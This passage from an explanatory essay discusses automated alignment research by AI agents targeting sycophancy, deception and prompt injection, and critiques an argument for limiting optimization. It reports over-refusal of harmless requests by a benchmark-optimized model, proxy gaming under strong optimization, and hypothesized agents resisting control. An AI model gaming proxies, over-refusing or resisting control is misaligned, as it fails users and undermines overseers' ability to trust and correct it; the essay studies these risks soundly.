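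According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the score on the unseen benchmark. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced misbehaviour in almost all the Petri audits. They also beat the proposals of 28 human researchers on the seven problems the humans attempted, although the humans could not test and revise their ideas.

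The successful methods changed both the data and the loss. Most built their training examples partly from the model's own answers, filtered by fixed rules. More than half used matched pairs, examples that differ only in the feature that should matter. One method for reducing deception paired true and false premises in otherwise identical prompts, so the model had to respond to whether the premise was true, not just to its presence. Moving the coin in CoinRun serves the same purpose.

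Chen and colleagues also tested how much the loss mattered on sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter model. They limited what the agents could change and compared the best results.

| What the agents could change | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Choice of public data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any permitted data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Any permitted data, plus a KL term in the loss | 18.7% |
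| Data, loss and any other permitted method | 26.4% |

The KL term trains the model to stay close to the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, for instance so that it gives similar answers with and without pressure from a user. The best unrestricted method also adjusted the copy's internal activations to make it less sycophantic before the model learned from it. Here the loss mattered much more than freedom to choose the data. But the comparison had one run per condition on one problem and didn't use the unseen benchmark or Petri.

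Another experiment suggests that changing only the data can sometimes produce much of the desired improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and could change only the training examples. After about 60 hours, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. However, the early version had already received some training on alignment-related data, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that measured its success, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

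Success also depended on what the agents were optimizing. When Chen and colleagues scored the agents on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), the best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0 per cent on a second benchmark, and on a third the model got worse (−11.9 per cent). In a longer run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring version scored more than twice as high as the best acceptable one, but it refused too many harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had added a check for this in advance, without which they would have selected a less useful model and recorded it as a much safer one.

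The study therefore supports the data-and-loss view for problems that people can already recognise and measure. It can't show what happens with problems that have no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise. Automated researchers could then produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers would wrongly conclude that the next system was safe.

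### Do small errors call for a limit on optimization?

Maier and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that no choice of data and loss would be enough, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a firm limit on optimization. Their argument has five steps:

1. Approximation, estimation and optimization error are never all exactly zero, so a trained model almost certainly fails to satisfy its objective perfectly.
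2. The objective is itself only a proxy, because nobody can express human preferences completely in a formula.
3. Under strong optimization, the difference between proxy and goal can make the goal worse while the proxy improves.
4. Nobody can locate the point where this begins, since that would require a formula for the goal.
5. For almost any goal, a capable agent benefits from protecting itself, gaining resources and resisting control, so the failure would lead to an irreversible loss of control.

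They suggest stopping optimization early or limiting the size of the model class.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they establish only that some error exists. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that this is not enough, because theoretical results often compare a system with the best possible one, and a system can fall short of the best and still do a great deal of good. They propose two other reference points: the value if nobody deploys the system, and the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want.

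Suppose the world people have now is worth 100, a world indifferent to their wishes is worth 0, and the best possible system would achieve 150. A system that achieves 120 falls 30 short of the best but still leaves people better off. One that achieves 98 does slight harm, like a robot that knocks over a vase. One that achieves 10 loses 90 per cent of the difference between the two worlds. The three errors in the first step could produce any of these outcomes.

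Whether small errors can cause a catastrophe depends on where they occur. Suppose the proxy is within ε of the true value for every output the system could produce. Then the output with the highest proxy score has a true value within 2ε of the best possible. This is because its true value is at least its proxy score minus ε, its proxy score is at least that of the truly best output, and that output's proxy score is at least the best true value minus ε. Errors that are small for every output therefore do little harm, however hard the system optimizes the proxy.

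Training and testing usually control only the average error, which is a much weaker guarantee. Maier and colleagues are right that a tiny average error can become a very large one when outputs are selected by their proxy score. If one output in a million has a proxy score 1,000 points too high and all the others are exact, the average error is 0.001. Drawing 100 outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one will turn up such an output about once in 10,000 attempts. Drawing a million will do so in 63 per cent of attempts.

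But their claim that the danger point is impossible to locate is too strong for simple kinds of optimization. Best-of-n sampling makes any output at most n times as likely as before, so the average true value can't fall by more than n + 1 times the average size of the error. With an average error of 0.001, best-of-100 can lower it by at most about 0.1. Developers who know the average error can therefore find a safe limit without a formula for the goal.

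Measuring that average is the difficult part, because a random check of 10,000 outputs would have a 99 per cent chance of missing an error that occurs once in a million outputs. Developers can do better if they know that no error exceeds some size, for example because both the score and the possible harm have limits. Suppose no error can exceed 10 points and careful reviewers find no errors in 10,000 random outputs. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, at most about 3 outputs in 10,000 have errors, the average error is at most 0.003 points, and best-of-10 can lower the true value by no more than 0.033 points. Errors have no such limit when an agent can take irreversible actions, and the low-stakes argument also fails in that case.

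The third step relies on the results about heavy-tailed discrepancies. Maier and colleagues argue that such discrepancies are a plausible default for general-purpose systems because a proxy can omit many aspects of human preferences. This argument is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement, and the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. The fifth step is also open to question. Maier and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on it and cite philosophers who dispute that capable agents would inevitably seek such things.

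Their two proposed limits, stopping early and restricting the model class, have different effects. Stopping early limits how far a policy can exploit its objective, while restricting the model class could make the objective worse if developers apply it to the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies could safely optimize further against larger reward models than against smaller ones. A team that wants a limit should therefore restrict the policy's optimization rather than the reward model's ability to represent what people want.

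Stopping early may sometimes sacrifice very little improvement. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods their agents found for reducing deception and audited four of them with Petri, where lower scores are safer. The original model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the top-ranked method by 6.6. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each problem are too few to show that the gains level off.
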